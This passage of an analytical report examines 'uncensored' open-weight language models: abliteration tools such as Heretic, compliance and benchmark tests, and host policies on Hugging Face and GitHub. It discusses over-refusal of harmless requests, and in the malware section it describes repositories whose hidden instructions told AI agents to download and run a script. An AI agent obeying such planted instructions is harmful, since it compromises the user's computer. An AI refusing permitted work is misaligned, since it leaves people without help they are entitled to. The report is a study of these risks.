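| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 68.3% |

The change of judge is the most likely reason for the different results. A judge that missed about one compliant reply in 14 would lower 80.0% to 74.1% and 19.2% to 17.8%, which is close to the preprint's 18.8%. The two versions describe the categories of request differently, so edits to the requests may also have contributed.

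The journal figure is better to quote, although it depends on one person's idea of what counts as partial compliance. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* used several judges and checked them against a small set of human labels. Unlike Sokhansanj, it also mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. Its judges decided only whether a model had refused, so they had less room to disagree but counted a vague reply the same as a detailed one.

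### The *Financial Times* and Alice

For a May 2026 report, the *Financial Times* used Heretic to alter Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. According to *The Irish Times*, the altered model answered questions on subjects that the original had refused to discuss. The *Financial Times* and Alice also got altered models to answer requests about weapons, malware and child exploitation. The report describes individual replies but gives no compliance rates, so it does not show how often the altered models would still have refused.

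A month earlier, Alice had published its own test results in a blog post by Iftach Orr (2026), *Millions Download Dangerous LLMs*. The post describes using Heretic on six models and giving the originals and the altered versions 110 requests in six categories. The originals consistently refused, while the altered versions answered between 96% and 100% of the requests. Nvidia's Nemotron went from refusing every request to answering every one.

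This is a cleaner test of the alteration than Sokhansanj's because it compares each model with its own original. But Alice made the six altered models itself, so the results are evidence about Heretic and only indirectly about the files that millions of people download. Sokhansanj tested other people's uploads from before Heretic existed, which may be one reason his average is lower. His requests about bias would also have lowered it. Several of the sample requests in Orr's post state a criminal purpose, which a real criminal would have little reason to do, and this makes them easy for an unaltered model to recognise and refuse.

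Orr also concludes that the strength of a model's original safety training did not affect how well it resisted alteration. His test could hardly have detected such an effect, because all the original models refused consistently.

Alice sells AI security services and ends the post by inviting readers to see how it detects dangerous activity, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious. Sokhansanj, who reported no outside funding, also found a large rise in compliance, so there is no good reason to doubt the basic result. Orr's claim that any teenager can immediately get detailed instructions for serious crimes needs more support, because he counted replies without establishing whether they were correct.

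### Answering is not the same as helping

A model can comply with a dangerous request and still give an answer that is wrong, too vague to follow, or no better than what a search engine would find. Interpretic AI, which released an altered version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in October 2026, acknowledges this problem in its own results. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, reports that the company asked both versions 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Another language model judged 98 of the original's answers (86.7%) and four of the altered model's (3.5%) to be censored.

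Interpretic warned that a substantive answer may still be wrong. The questions came from a paper in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, which found that Chinese models refused more often than other models and gave more inaccurate answers. Removing refusals could therefore expose an inaccurate answer the model learned in training. Interpretic did not name the model it used as a judge, and the digest found no independent replication by 1 November.

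Answers to dangerous requests are harder to check for correctness. Few people are qualified to mark them, and publishing a marking scheme could spread hazardous information. An AI judge can check whether a reply is confident and detailed, but it cannot determine from the text alone whether the instructions would work.

A test of added danger would have to measure what people can do with a model's help. Researchers could give volunteers a safe task that requires similar skills to a harmful one and assign them at random to two groups. One group would use an altered model, and the other would use the original and a search engine. Specialists who did not know which group a volunteer belonged to would mark the results. The quantity of interest is:

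added danger = success rate with the altered model − success rate without it

Suppose that 12 out of 100 volunteers succeeded at a task with the altered model and 11 out of 100 succeeded without it. The difference would be one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, even if the alteration had raised compliance from 0% to 100%. The difference could be much larger for a task in which people get stuck on something the original model refuses to explain.

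The volunteers' skills matter too, since an expert may need no help and a beginner may not spot a serious mistake. Both groups should be free to look things up, because a model can use information in a prompt that it never learned in training. They should also be able to combine models, because testing each model alone can miss what the models can do together. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers developed ransomware using an uncensored model and a more capable one that still had its safeguards.

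None of the compliance tests measured this difference, so a compliance rate of 80% doesn't show how much easier the altered models make crime, or whether they make it easier at all.

### What one popular model lost

Sokhansanj writes that altered models perform about as well as their originals on harmless tasks, but his test contained only unsafe requests. He based the claim partly on the altered models returning errors in only 0.6% of cases and nonsense in 2.6%. A model that rarely produces nonsense can still have become worse at mathematics or medicine.

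An independent tester made a more direct comparison between Qwen3.5-27B and an abliterated version of it with about 216,000 downloads. The version's producer described the method used to make it as a crude proof of concept. The tester ran both models on two standard sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers school and university subjects, and TruthfulQA contains questions to which the popular answer is false.

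| Test | Original | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 84.44% | 83.78% |
| MMLU, humanities only | 78.47% | 77.05% |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 40.27% | 34.52% |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | 58.25% | 51.39% |

The overall loss on MMLU is about one question in 150, which may be chance. The loss on TruthfulQA is much larger. That set has 817 questions, and the altered model got 47 fewer right in the version with one correct answer. In the other version, the score for each question is the share of probability that the model gives to true answers:

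score = total probability of the true answers / total probability of all the answers offered

People who download this model might notice no difference when they use it for schoolwork, but they could get worse answers when they ask about a popular health myth.

It is less clear that the model has become less truthful. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* points out that false answers in TruthfulQA are often smooth, familiar phrases, while the true ones are flat and technical. For example, the false answer that swallowed gum takes seven years to digest is catchier than the true one, that it passes through the digestive system. If abliteration made a model favour fluent phrases, its score would fall even if its knowledge were intact.

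To examine this, the article defines a "truth margin" for each question:

margin = average log-probability per token of the best true answer − average log-probability per token of the best false answer

Averaging over the tokens prevents an answer from scoring lower merely because it is longer. If the margin on the gum question fell from +0.30 to +0.10, the model would still prefer the true answer, but less strongly. An ordinary score would not show that change, because it records only the questions where the margin falls below zero. Comparing margins on questions whose true and false answers are equally fluent would help separate a change of style from a loss of truthfulness.

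These scores come from one model altered by one producer, so they don't show how much safety removal typically lowers a model's performance. The Qwen digest describes a narrower alteration that seems to have done less damage. Hirundo, a company that evaluates and corrects open-weight models, retrained a Qwen coding model to remove political bias. Hirundo tested its own version on ten programming tasks and found it about as likely as the original to produce working programs, and about as likely to produce programs that attackers could break into.

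### "Uncensored" models that still hold back

A model labelled uncensored may still refuse some requests. The altered models in Sokhansanj's test failed to comply with a fifth of requests on average, and few of those failures were nonsense or errors. The failure rate varied between models, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, so the label is a poor guide to how any particular model will behave.

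In April 2026 Morgin.ai described a kind of withholding that a refusal test would miss. According to *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, a summary by the aggregator Feedbagel, the work began with a failed attempt to retrain a model for a political trading simulation. The researchers then compared seven models from five developers, using versions that had not yet been trained to act as chatbots. Models whose developers had filtered the training text for safety gave charged words much less probability than models trained on open data did, an effect the researchers called a "flinch".

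For example, a model trained on open data might give a charged word an 8% chance of coming next in a sentence, while a filtered model gives it 1% and a blander word a higher chance (these numbers are invented). A test that counts refusals would classify the filtered model as uncensored, because it has not refused anything. Abliteration targets refusals, so there is little reason to expect it to restore words that the model learned to avoid much earlier.

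The gap may have causes other than filtering, because models from different developers differ in many other ways. For instance, a developer that used fewer novels or forum posts might produce a model with a milder vocabulary without intending to censor anything. A better test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered.

### Malware in five repositories

In November 2026, technology sites in several countries reported that "uncensored" models on Hugging Face contained malware. The reports are based on one investigation by a security researcher named Düzgün. The Russian site iXBT reported in *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) that he had examined 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000. An article by 黃浩晉 for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, attributes the investigation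 to a security group called Malspark.

Only two of the five models reported to contain malware had names that advertised safety removal. One of those two looked like a compressed copy of an abliterated model from a well-known producer. The other three were models for programming. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of an article by the Japanese site Gigazine, describes all five as uncensored, which overstates the connection between the malware and safety removal.

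In the two repositories labelled uncensored, the attacker hid a Windows program at the end of the model file. Software for running models ignores that part of the file, so the models chatted normally. The attacker uploaded the models on 14 and 16 November and waited until 26 November to change the chat template, the text that tells the software how to lay out a conversation. From then on, each reply began with a command that would launch the hidden program.

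Chatting with the model could not infect a computer unless the user also ran the command. Running it gave the attacker access to saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, keystrokes and the webcam. The program also mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. 黃 says the first uploads were clean, whereas HeadTopics says they already contained the program but had no means of starting it. Either way, someone who tried the model in its first ten days would have seen nothing wrong.

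The three programming models were aimed at AI agents, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. Hidden instructions told the agent to download and run a script, and an agent allowed to act without confirmation could have done so without the user noticing. Düzgün could not determine what the script contained.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them two days later. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be far lower, since many downloads were probably automated or came from people who never ran the command.

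Attackers have also spread malware under ordinary labels. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that detects personal information (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the copy had recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, figures the attackers had probably inflated to make it look trustworthy. HiddenLayer linked six more repositories to the same malware, and only one of them had "uncensored" in its name.

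People who wanted Privacy Filter could have avoided the fake by downloading the model from OpenAI's own account. But Google does not publish an uncensored Gemma, so anyone who wants one has to trust a stranger's upload or alter the model themselves.

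## What makers, users and critics say

Eric Hartford's 2023 essay "Uncensored Models" contains most of the arguments that makers of these models still use. He wrote that a program on his own computer should do what he wants, that refusal training imposes one culture's values on everybody, and that it interferes with legal uses such as writing a novel with evil characters. Many open models of the time had learned to refuse by imitating ChatGPT's answers, so he saw OpenAI's preferences in other developers' models. Weidmann, who released Heretic two years later, was more concerned with power and with who would control the models people rely on to understand the world.

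### Ownership and other people

Hartford compared a language model to a toaster, a car and a knife, which all do what their owners want. This is a good argument for letting people alter software in private, but it is less convincing when other people are at risk. A car's owner still has to obey rules that protect people outside the car, and someone who loses money to a scam written with an altered model had no say in whether it was altered.

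Someone who removes the refusals from Gemma at home changes only their own copy, but a producer who uploads the result gives it to strangers whose plans the producer doesn't know. Owning the copy doesn't by itself justify sharing it, so the producer also needs to argue that the good those strangers will do with the model outweighs the harm.

Weidmann put the responsibility on the person who misuses the model. He said in the NPR report on WXXI News that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". Most countries hold users responsible in this way for kitchen knives, and this works fairly well because one knife can do limited damage and the police can often find whoever used it. It works less well if a tool can help one person harm thousands, or if nobody can see the misuse until afterwards, as with a model running on the user's own machine.

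### One culture's values

Hartford argues that there is no single correct set of values for a model, and that every political, religious or national group deserves a model that suits it. Chinese models provide some support for this argument. Interpretic AI's altered Qwen answered nearly all the politically sensitive questions that the original had avoided, and few people outside the Chinese government would call those refusals a safety feature.

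The argument that refusals impose American values doesn't cover every refusal. Fraud is a crime in China as well as in the United States, so refusing to help with it doesn't impose American values. Removing refusals also leaves most of a model's cultural slant in place, because that slant comes from its training text. People with different values who download the same uncensored model still get the same opinions from it.

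Hartford answered that people should start with a model that has no refusals and then add their own values. This is a sensible plan for a church or school that can retrain a model, but most people who download a compressed copy just start chatting with it, and nothing requires them to add any values. Developers can also make narrower changes. Hirundo retrained a Qwen model to remove only political bias, which addresses the complaint about imposed values without making the model more willing to help with fraud.

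### Harmless requests

Models do refuse harmless requests. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused benign questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The complaints don't show how often this happened. Safety removal tools could not have fixed Fable 5, because Anthropic keeps its weights private, but those customers might still have had a reason to switch to an open model with its safety behaviour removed.

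Two critics who warned about altered models in an NPR report also accepted that some people need a model that complies. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, said that models without guardrails can help catch bad actors and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre, said that law enforcement might use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

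But removing refusals affects harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 5 out of every 100 harmless requests and 80 out of every 100 harmful ones (these numbers are invented). A good correction would make the model answer the 5 harmless requests and still refuse the 80 harmful ones. Safety removal makes it answer the 5 and most of the 80 as well. Orr complained that altered models proofread emails "with the same enthusiasm" as they explain how to build a dirty bomb.

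Retraining can be just as indiscriminate. Lin and colleagues found eight scripts that makers had used to clean their training data. The scripts searched for stock refusal phrases and deleted the conversations that contained them, whether or not the refusal was justified.

Lin and colleagues tested their 84 uncensored models alongside 22 that still had safeguards. They sent each model 55 requests, five from each of 11 categories, and counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of 227 common refusal phrases. The difference between the two groups varied by category, as the results for five of the categories show.

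| Category of request | Answered by uncensored models | Answered by models with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 89% | 30% |
| Political campaigning | 81% | 22% |
| Fraud and deception | 79% | 25% |
| Tailored financial advice | 53% | 23% |
| Adult content | 40% | 15% |

The gap was about 59 percentage points for both malware and political campaigning, but only 25 for adult content. Makers often defend these models by pointing to novels and erotic fiction, yet the uncensored models complied least with requests for adult content. The comparison is rough because five requests is a small sample for a category, and these came from a set designed to be harmful, so they may have been worse than anything a novelist would ask.

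Financial advice shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as over-refusal. The test classes requests for personal financial advice as harmful, in line with some companies' rules for their models, but a user with an ordinary question about a pension would probably see a refusal as excessive caution.

### Information that is already public

Weidmann told NPR that an AI model is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. This comparison supports the common defence that a model's refusal doesn't stop anyone from finding information that is already in libraries and on the web. This is often true. For example, a model that explains in general terms how a well-known poison affects the body adds little to an encyclopaedia. But this also reduces the benefit of removing safety behaviour, since a curious person can use the encyclopaedia instead.

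The defence that a model's answers are already on the web fails when the model does more than repeat published facts. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, a model's capability limits the help it could provide, while its guardrails and disposition determine what it shares. A weak model may have little to offer beyond what it has read, so losing its refusals makes little difference. A stronger one may be able to give help that isn't already on the web, such as writing a program for a particular purpose, finding the mistake in a failed attempt or combining facts scattered across many documents.

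Output can be harmful without containing secret information. A criminal who asks for a thousand scam messages, each adapted to its recipient, learns nothing new but saves a great deal of work. The comparison with a search engine fails here because a search engine doesn't write the messages.

Hunter was more worried about encouragement. He said it was "jarring" to see the "bubbly persona" of some abliterated models treat a bomb plot as a great idea, and he imagined the effect on somebody with no other social contact. Unlike a page of search results, these models can praise the user. His concern is plausible, but it rests on demonstrations and a hypothetical user, not on evidence that an altered model has pushed anyone towards violence.

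Refusals also do not prevent all misuse. WXXI News reports that people have used popular chatbots with their guardrails intact to plan mass violence. The harm done by removing refusals therefore depends on how many people they had been stopping, which the tests of altered models did not measure.

### Weidmann on power and freedom of thought

In his farewell notice, Weidmann described AI as a lens on the world and linked control over models to freedom of thought. He had made a related argument to NPR in May, saying that if only the powerful had access to unrestricted models, this would "lock in power structure forever". He also objected to the "stifling intellectual climate" that he thought a few large companies were creating by deciding what was acceptable.

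If millions of people learn about history and politics from a handful of models, the companies that train those models gain influence over what people believe. From this reasonable worry, Weidmann concluded that people need models whose restrictions they can remove. When a model refuses to discuss a political subject, removing its restrictions would at least let the user get an answer.

Abliteration would do much less about a model's slant than about its refusals. A user who gets a refusal can look elsewhere, but a slanted or incomplete answer is harder to spot, and abliteration does not correct it. Interpretic warned that its altered Qwen might still give wrong answers to the political questions it no longer avoided. Someone who trusts a model because it is "uncensored" could also check its answers less carefully.

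Freedom of thought is a strong reason to let people read about extremist movements or argue for unpopular opinions, but a weak one for supplying working malware, because the person asking wants to use it on somebody else's computer. Weidmann's program removed refusals in both cases.

His point about power is harder to dismiss. Hunter's suggestion that law enforcement might use modified models is an example of the unequal access that Weidmann feared. Many societies let the police have equipment that the public may not, but usually expect some public control over how the police use it. Removing safety behaviour from open models can only partly remedy unequal access, because the most advanced models are closed.

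### Abliteration.ai

In September 2026, Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, began selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before. Gizmodo reported that the startup promised AI that "doesn't say no" and marketed the model for offensive cybersecurity, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents.

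The startup does not publish the altered weights. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the startup runs the model itself and charges for access, and that it says it altered GLM-5.3 itself. The startup's website promises that the original's reasoning and coding ability "carry over unchanged". Promoters of Heretic had made similar promises. An independent test of an abliterated Qwen model found losses that its users might not notice.

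SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary for security professionals of a TechCrunch report, quotes the service's co-founder, named only as Devon, as saying that defenders should be able to "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors. For instance, a bank that wants to test whether its customer-service agent will leak account details can't use a model that refuses to write the attack.

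However, a criminal who wants to rob the bank needs the same attack. The difference is that one customer has the bank's permission, which a supplier can confirm only by finding out who its customers are and what they intend to test. SC Media reported that the company did not yet have robust identity checks. That is a serious weakness in a service whose main justification is that it helps defenders.

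A spokesperson for the startup told Gizmodo that its models will not generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and SC Media reported that the startup was working on preventing violence. So despite its advertising, the startup accepts that a model should sometimes refuse requests, and its disagreement with Anthropic or OpenAI is about which ones. It also offers customers a moderation layer for adding their own guardrails, much as Hartford had proposed.

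Because the weights stay on its servers, the startup can change the model or close a customer's account, which a producer on Hugging Face cannot do once people have downloaded a file. A hosted service could therefore be safer than a public upload. It is also easier to use, since a customer can reach the altered model through a web browser, without technical skill or a powerful computer.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety organisation, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. The comparison is a little misleading, because an altered model doesn't intend harm and will help someone prevent a crime as readily as it will help someone commit one. His prediction is more useful, because evidence from criminal forums can at least partly test it.

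Other critics worried more about the market. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, told his audience to expect a "grey market" of companies selling models that are effectively jailbroken. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was alarmed that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

Security firms disagreed about whether they needed the product. SC Media reported that some valued such models for advanced red teaming, while others preferred to retrain existing ones. A firm that retrains a model for its own tests can keep it private. This suggests that defenders don't always need a publicly available service, although small firms may lack the staff to retrain models.

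### What criminals' posts show

Lin and colleagues looked for uncensored models on three underground forums that earlier research had linked to malicious AI services. They searched for 1,124 keywords taken from the names of models on their list and collected 16,106 listings. They filtered these with 145 terms related to language models and checked the text and images of the remaining listings by hand. This left 32 listings, which mentioned 61 uncensored models.

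Twenty of the 32 promoted an application. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to commercial criminal chatbots, and one of them shared code for it. The advertised purposes included erotic role-play, hacking and malicious code.

The 32 listings are only 0.2% of the 16,106, but that percentage does not measure criminals' interest in uncensored models. The 16,106 includes every listing that matched a keyword, and most of them evidently had nothing to do with language models. The search would also have missed sellers who did not name the model behind their service. The search results are good evidence that some criminals discuss and advertise these models, but they do not reliably show how many use them.

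It also doesn't show that they needed models with their safety behaviour removed. The seller of WormGPT claimed to use GPT-J, which nobody had trained to refuse. If the claim was true, one of the best-known criminal chatbots didn't depend on the work of people like Hartford or Weidmann. Criminals can also use jailbreaks. An earlier study of 212 malicious AI services, cited by Lin and colleagues, found that sellers relied on both jailbreaks and uncensored models.

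More recent anecdotes do involve safety removal. Alice found a user on a cybercrime forum asking how to get round a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. WXXI News reported both cases. Neither case establishes that an altered model gave correct information or that anyone acted on it.

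### Fiction, role-play and private use

Uploaders often describe what their models are for, which gives a broader picture than forum posts. Lin and colleagues sorted 61 descriptive tags into ten purposes, then searched for those tags in the descriptions of all 11,598 models on their list. A model could have more than one purpose. They checked 100 models by hand and found that the method had classified 93 correctly.

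| Purpose in the model's description | Models | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Explicit role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Explicit storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
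| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

Sex and fiction appear far more often in these descriptions than security work, although Abliteration.ai and other companies give security as their main reason for offering such models. Hartford was more candid, and his essay defended erotic role-play as a legitimate use. Most of the models on the list are compressed copies, so a role-play model popular with redistributors would be counted many times. The figures are also based on uploaders' descriptions rather than actual use, and someone could download a role-play model to write advertising copy.

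Lin and colleagues call all ten purposes "malicious functionalities", a label that is hard to defend for medical advice. They also classed 43 of the 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models as malicious, but only 10 of these offered help with hacking or malicious code. The other 33 were included only because they offered explicit role-play or storytelling. If erotic fiction for adults is not a crime, there is much less evidence of criminal services than the figure of 43 suggests.

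The role-play subscription site with more than 14,000 active users reportedly hosted prompts associated with child sexual abuse. It banned the prompts and began removing them, but some users looked for ways to evade the ban. "Explicit role-play" can therefore mean legal fiction or material that is illegal in many countries, and a count of applications does not distinguish between them.

The same site offers unusually good evidence of demand. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts on its Discord server whose owners said they had paid for membership, which started at $19.99 a month. The real number was probably higher, because not everyone who pays will mention it. Paying every month shows a more lasting interest than a single download, although subscribers may also have wanted features of the more expensive memberships, such as voice calls or access to GPT-4.

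Far less is known about research and private use. Someone who uses an altered model at home to translate insults or draft a crime novel leaves no public trace unless they mention it. WXXI News reported that several people on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography.

What is known about users' motives comes mainly from people who chose to speak, who are unlikely to be typical. Makers want to justify their work, and users who post about refusals are often annoyed. Alice and the Counter Extremism Project look for dangerous behaviour and report what they find. Lin and colleagues read descriptions and posts but did not question users, and their university's ethics board classed the project as "Not Human Subjects Research".

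A good survey would need to reach beyond the enthusiasts on r/LocalLLaMA, perhaps through a general sample of people who run models at home. It could ask what they last used an uncensored model for, whether an ordinary model had refused the same request, and what they would have done without the uncensored one. Even an anonymous survey would probably undercount criminal use, since few people would admit to it.

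## What Hugging Face, GitHub and other hosts have done

Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored models, GitHub hosts Heretic, and Ollama offers Dolphin in its own catalogue. All three companies forbid illegal content, and their rules let them remove particular models or programs. None has clearly banned removing safety behaviour from models.

### The written rules

Hugging Face's Content Policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces the policy's main prohibitions in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* and *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. GitHub's rules are in its Acceptable Use Policies, and Ollama's are in its *Terms of Service* (2026).

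| Host | What it forbids | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | "Terrorist Content"; "any sexual Content involving minors"; content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" | No quoted clause mentions refusals or uncensored models |
| GitHub | Content that "is unlawful or promotes unlawful activities" or "directly supports unlawful active attack or malware campaigns" | "Dual-use content", which has both legitimate and harmful uses |
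| Ollama | Using the service to transmit "harmful, offensive, or illegal content" | No clause mentions uncensored models |

Hugging Face's ban on content that attempts to "generate" malicious code could apply to uncensored models, many of which will write malware on request, but some ordinary models will too. Lin and colleagues found that models with safeguards answered 30% of requests for malware, so a ban on every model that can write it would remove many developers' official releases. The word "attempts" suggests a narrower rule that covers models built to produce malware but not a general-purpose model such as an abliterated Gemma.

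Another, stricter clause requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material". A producer who removes a model's refusals probably increases that risk, and would seem to breach the clause unless they add some other protection. It is unclear whether the clause binds all users. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* applies it to all users in its summary, but elsewhere describes it as a duty of Australian users. Hugging Face has left thousands of uncensored models online, so it evidently does not treat the clause as a general ban on them.

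Hugging Face could act against these models without changing its policy, because it reserves the right to moderate "other types of Content" as machine learning advances. ConductAtlas quotes it as promising to "hold consent as a core value" when it does so. Consent was also a main theme of the company's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). Consent is a useful test for a sexual deepfake, which shows a real person who never agreed to it, but it is less useful for an uncensored text model, which depicts nobody and was chosen by its user. Someone may later use the model to defraud a person who did not consent, but a moderator cannot know that from the upload.

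GitHub's rule on malware defines "technical harms" narrowly, as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service and data loss. It also exempts projects that had a dual-use purpose before anyone abused them. Heretic edits a model on the user's own computer, which causes none of these harms. Even the nine dedicated malware generators that 10a Labs found on GitHub might be allowed if their makers could present them as tools for security research.

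If people abuse dual-use content very widely, GitHub may restrict access to it to disrupt an attack that is using the site. It usually requires people to log in to see the content, and removes it only as a last resort. GitHub says it does not aim to purge such content, or copies of it, "in perpetuity", so the policy would be a poor basis for trying to eliminate Heretic.

GitHub proposed in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) to treat deepfake tools much as it treats malware, by banning "actively harmful projects" while allowing dual-use ones. It also bans some tools for what they do, including software that bypasses checks on product licence keys. So it could ban programs that remove refusals, but its general rules did not mention them in June 2026.

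Ollama's rules are worded so broadly that they could prohibit a rude poem. The company's catalogue, which includes Dolphin, is a better guide to what it accepts.

Hugging Face said in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that, when judging models in general, it would consider a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. How people have used a model is hard to assess when they run it privately. The NPR report on WXXI News discussed whether hosts should restrict abliterated models but included no comment from Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether the company approves of them or has not decided.

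The chipmaker Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face. ConductAtlas, which had been archiving Hugging Face's Content Policy since May, had recorded no change to it by 21 October. Hugging Face could still have started enforcing the policy differently.

### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face has removed a language model over the harm its output might cause. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, released GPT-4chan on Hugging Face for anyone to download. He had retrained GPT-J, an open model, on millions of posts from /pol/, a board known for hateful and extremist content on the anonymous forum 4chan. He also let the model post on /pol/ through a bot without telling users that the posts were machine-written.

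Hugging Face first restricted access to the model, then disabled it. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, joined the discussion on the model's page, which was unusual for a moderation decision. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning what Kilcher had done.

Kilcher trained GPT-J to write like the users of /pol/, so the resulting model, GPT-4chan, often produced racist or sexist text. This was not safety removal, because GPT-J had no refusal training to remove. By contrast, an abliterated Gemma will normally give a soup recipe when asked for one, and the harm it might do depends much more on what the user asks for.

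The way Kilcher used the model also made the decision easier. Hugging Face knew who had made it and how he had used it on people who had not agreed to take part. When someone uploads an uncensored model, usually neither they nor the host knows how others will use it. GPT-4chan is a precedent for disabling a model that contains no malware, and for trying an access gate first, but it is weak evidence of how Hugging Face would treat thousands of models that answer ordinary questions normally.

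### Enforcement and the account that vanished

Banning a type of model would not necessarily remove it from Hugging Face. The site forbids sexual content made without consent, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there, with explicit file names, for generating pornographic images of female celebrities. A machine-written summary, OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), describes a test by the group AI Forensics in which seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nudes without the testers having to bypass safeguards. If moderators have not removed models with pornographic names, they would probably struggle to find uncensored chatbots with ordinary names.

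Hugging Face removes some repositories, including the five that contained malware in November 2026. The profile of the second-largest redistributor of uncensored models also disappeared, along with its 936 compressed copies, after 10a Labs finished collecting data in early March, but the reason is much less clear.

10a Labs does not say who removed the redistributor's copies or why. It uses the case to illustrate the limits of takedowns, which could suggest that Hugging Face acted, but the owner may have deleted the account. Removal over content is plausible, because the redistributor chose models described in terms linked to uncensoring. But 10a Labs reports no similar action against the largest redistributor, which had about three times as many copies.

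GitHub did not take down Heretic before Weidmann archived it himself.

### What deleting copies would achieve

The three largest redistributors made 4,205 (52%) of the 8,164 compressed copies in the 10a Labs data. Deleting all of those copies would leave 3,959 others, along with 3,471 originals and 547 merged models. One of the three accounts has already disappeared and its 936 copies are gone, so deleting the other two accounts' copies would now remove 3,269.

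A model stays available in compressed form as long as one copy survives. Suppose that each copy has a 52% chance of belonging to one of the three accounts, whoever made the others. For a model with k copies:

chance that no copy survives = 0.52ᵏ

A model with one copy would have a 52% chance of losing it. The chance of losing every copy falls to 27% with two copies and about 0.3% with nine. The busiest producer on Hugging Face averaged more than nine copies per original, so most of its models would probably survive. Deletion would mainly affect models that few people had copied. The calculation probably understates the losses, because a redistributor may publish the same model in several formats, and a host could delete all of them at once.

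Deleting originals would reduce supply even less. The 22 busiest producers made 31% of them, or nearly 1,100. If Hugging Face deleted all of these, it would remove about 49 repositories per account and leave the compressed copies online, while deleting the three redistributors' copies would remove about 1,400 per account.

This is why 10a Labs calls redistribution the "narrowest point" in the supply of uncensored models. It also says redistribution makes that supply persistent, because copies keep a model available after its original disappears. Many of those copies depend on the same few accounts. Without those accounts, people could still use copies from about a thousand smaller redistributors, models in Ollama's catalogue and files already on their own computers.

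How long a removal would last depends partly on whether other people re-upload the models, which 10a Labs did not measure. It says the vanished account's 936 copies "continue to persist" elsewhere but does not report finding any. It could have tested this claim by searching for the same models under other accounts.

The closest evidence comes from image models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users re-uploaded models from Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, to Hugging Face. The reporter found them through an archive site whose pages linked to Hugging Face "mirrors". Organised volunteers can evidently preserve thousands of models after one host deletes them. But the number of copies found does not show what share of the deleted models were re-uploaded, and people may have less reason to save an old uncensored chatbot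 when a newer one is available.

New uploads would also replace some of the lost supply. 10a Labs reports between 879 and 1,077 uploads a month in early 2026. Subtracting the recent average of 338 originals leaves roughly 540 to 740, most of them compressed copies. If the three largest redistributors made 52% of those, everyone else was adding about 260 to 355 a month. At that rate, they would need 12 to 16 months to add another 4,205. The reduction in supply would be substantial, but smaller redistributors could upload faster, especially if users sent requests to them instead.

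The best argument for removal is that many people will not make much effort to get an uncensored model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Sokhansanj found that a small share of accounts received most of the tracked downloads, so removing those accounts would force many people to look elsewhere. Someone who was only curious might give up at that point, though a determined criminal would probably find another copy.

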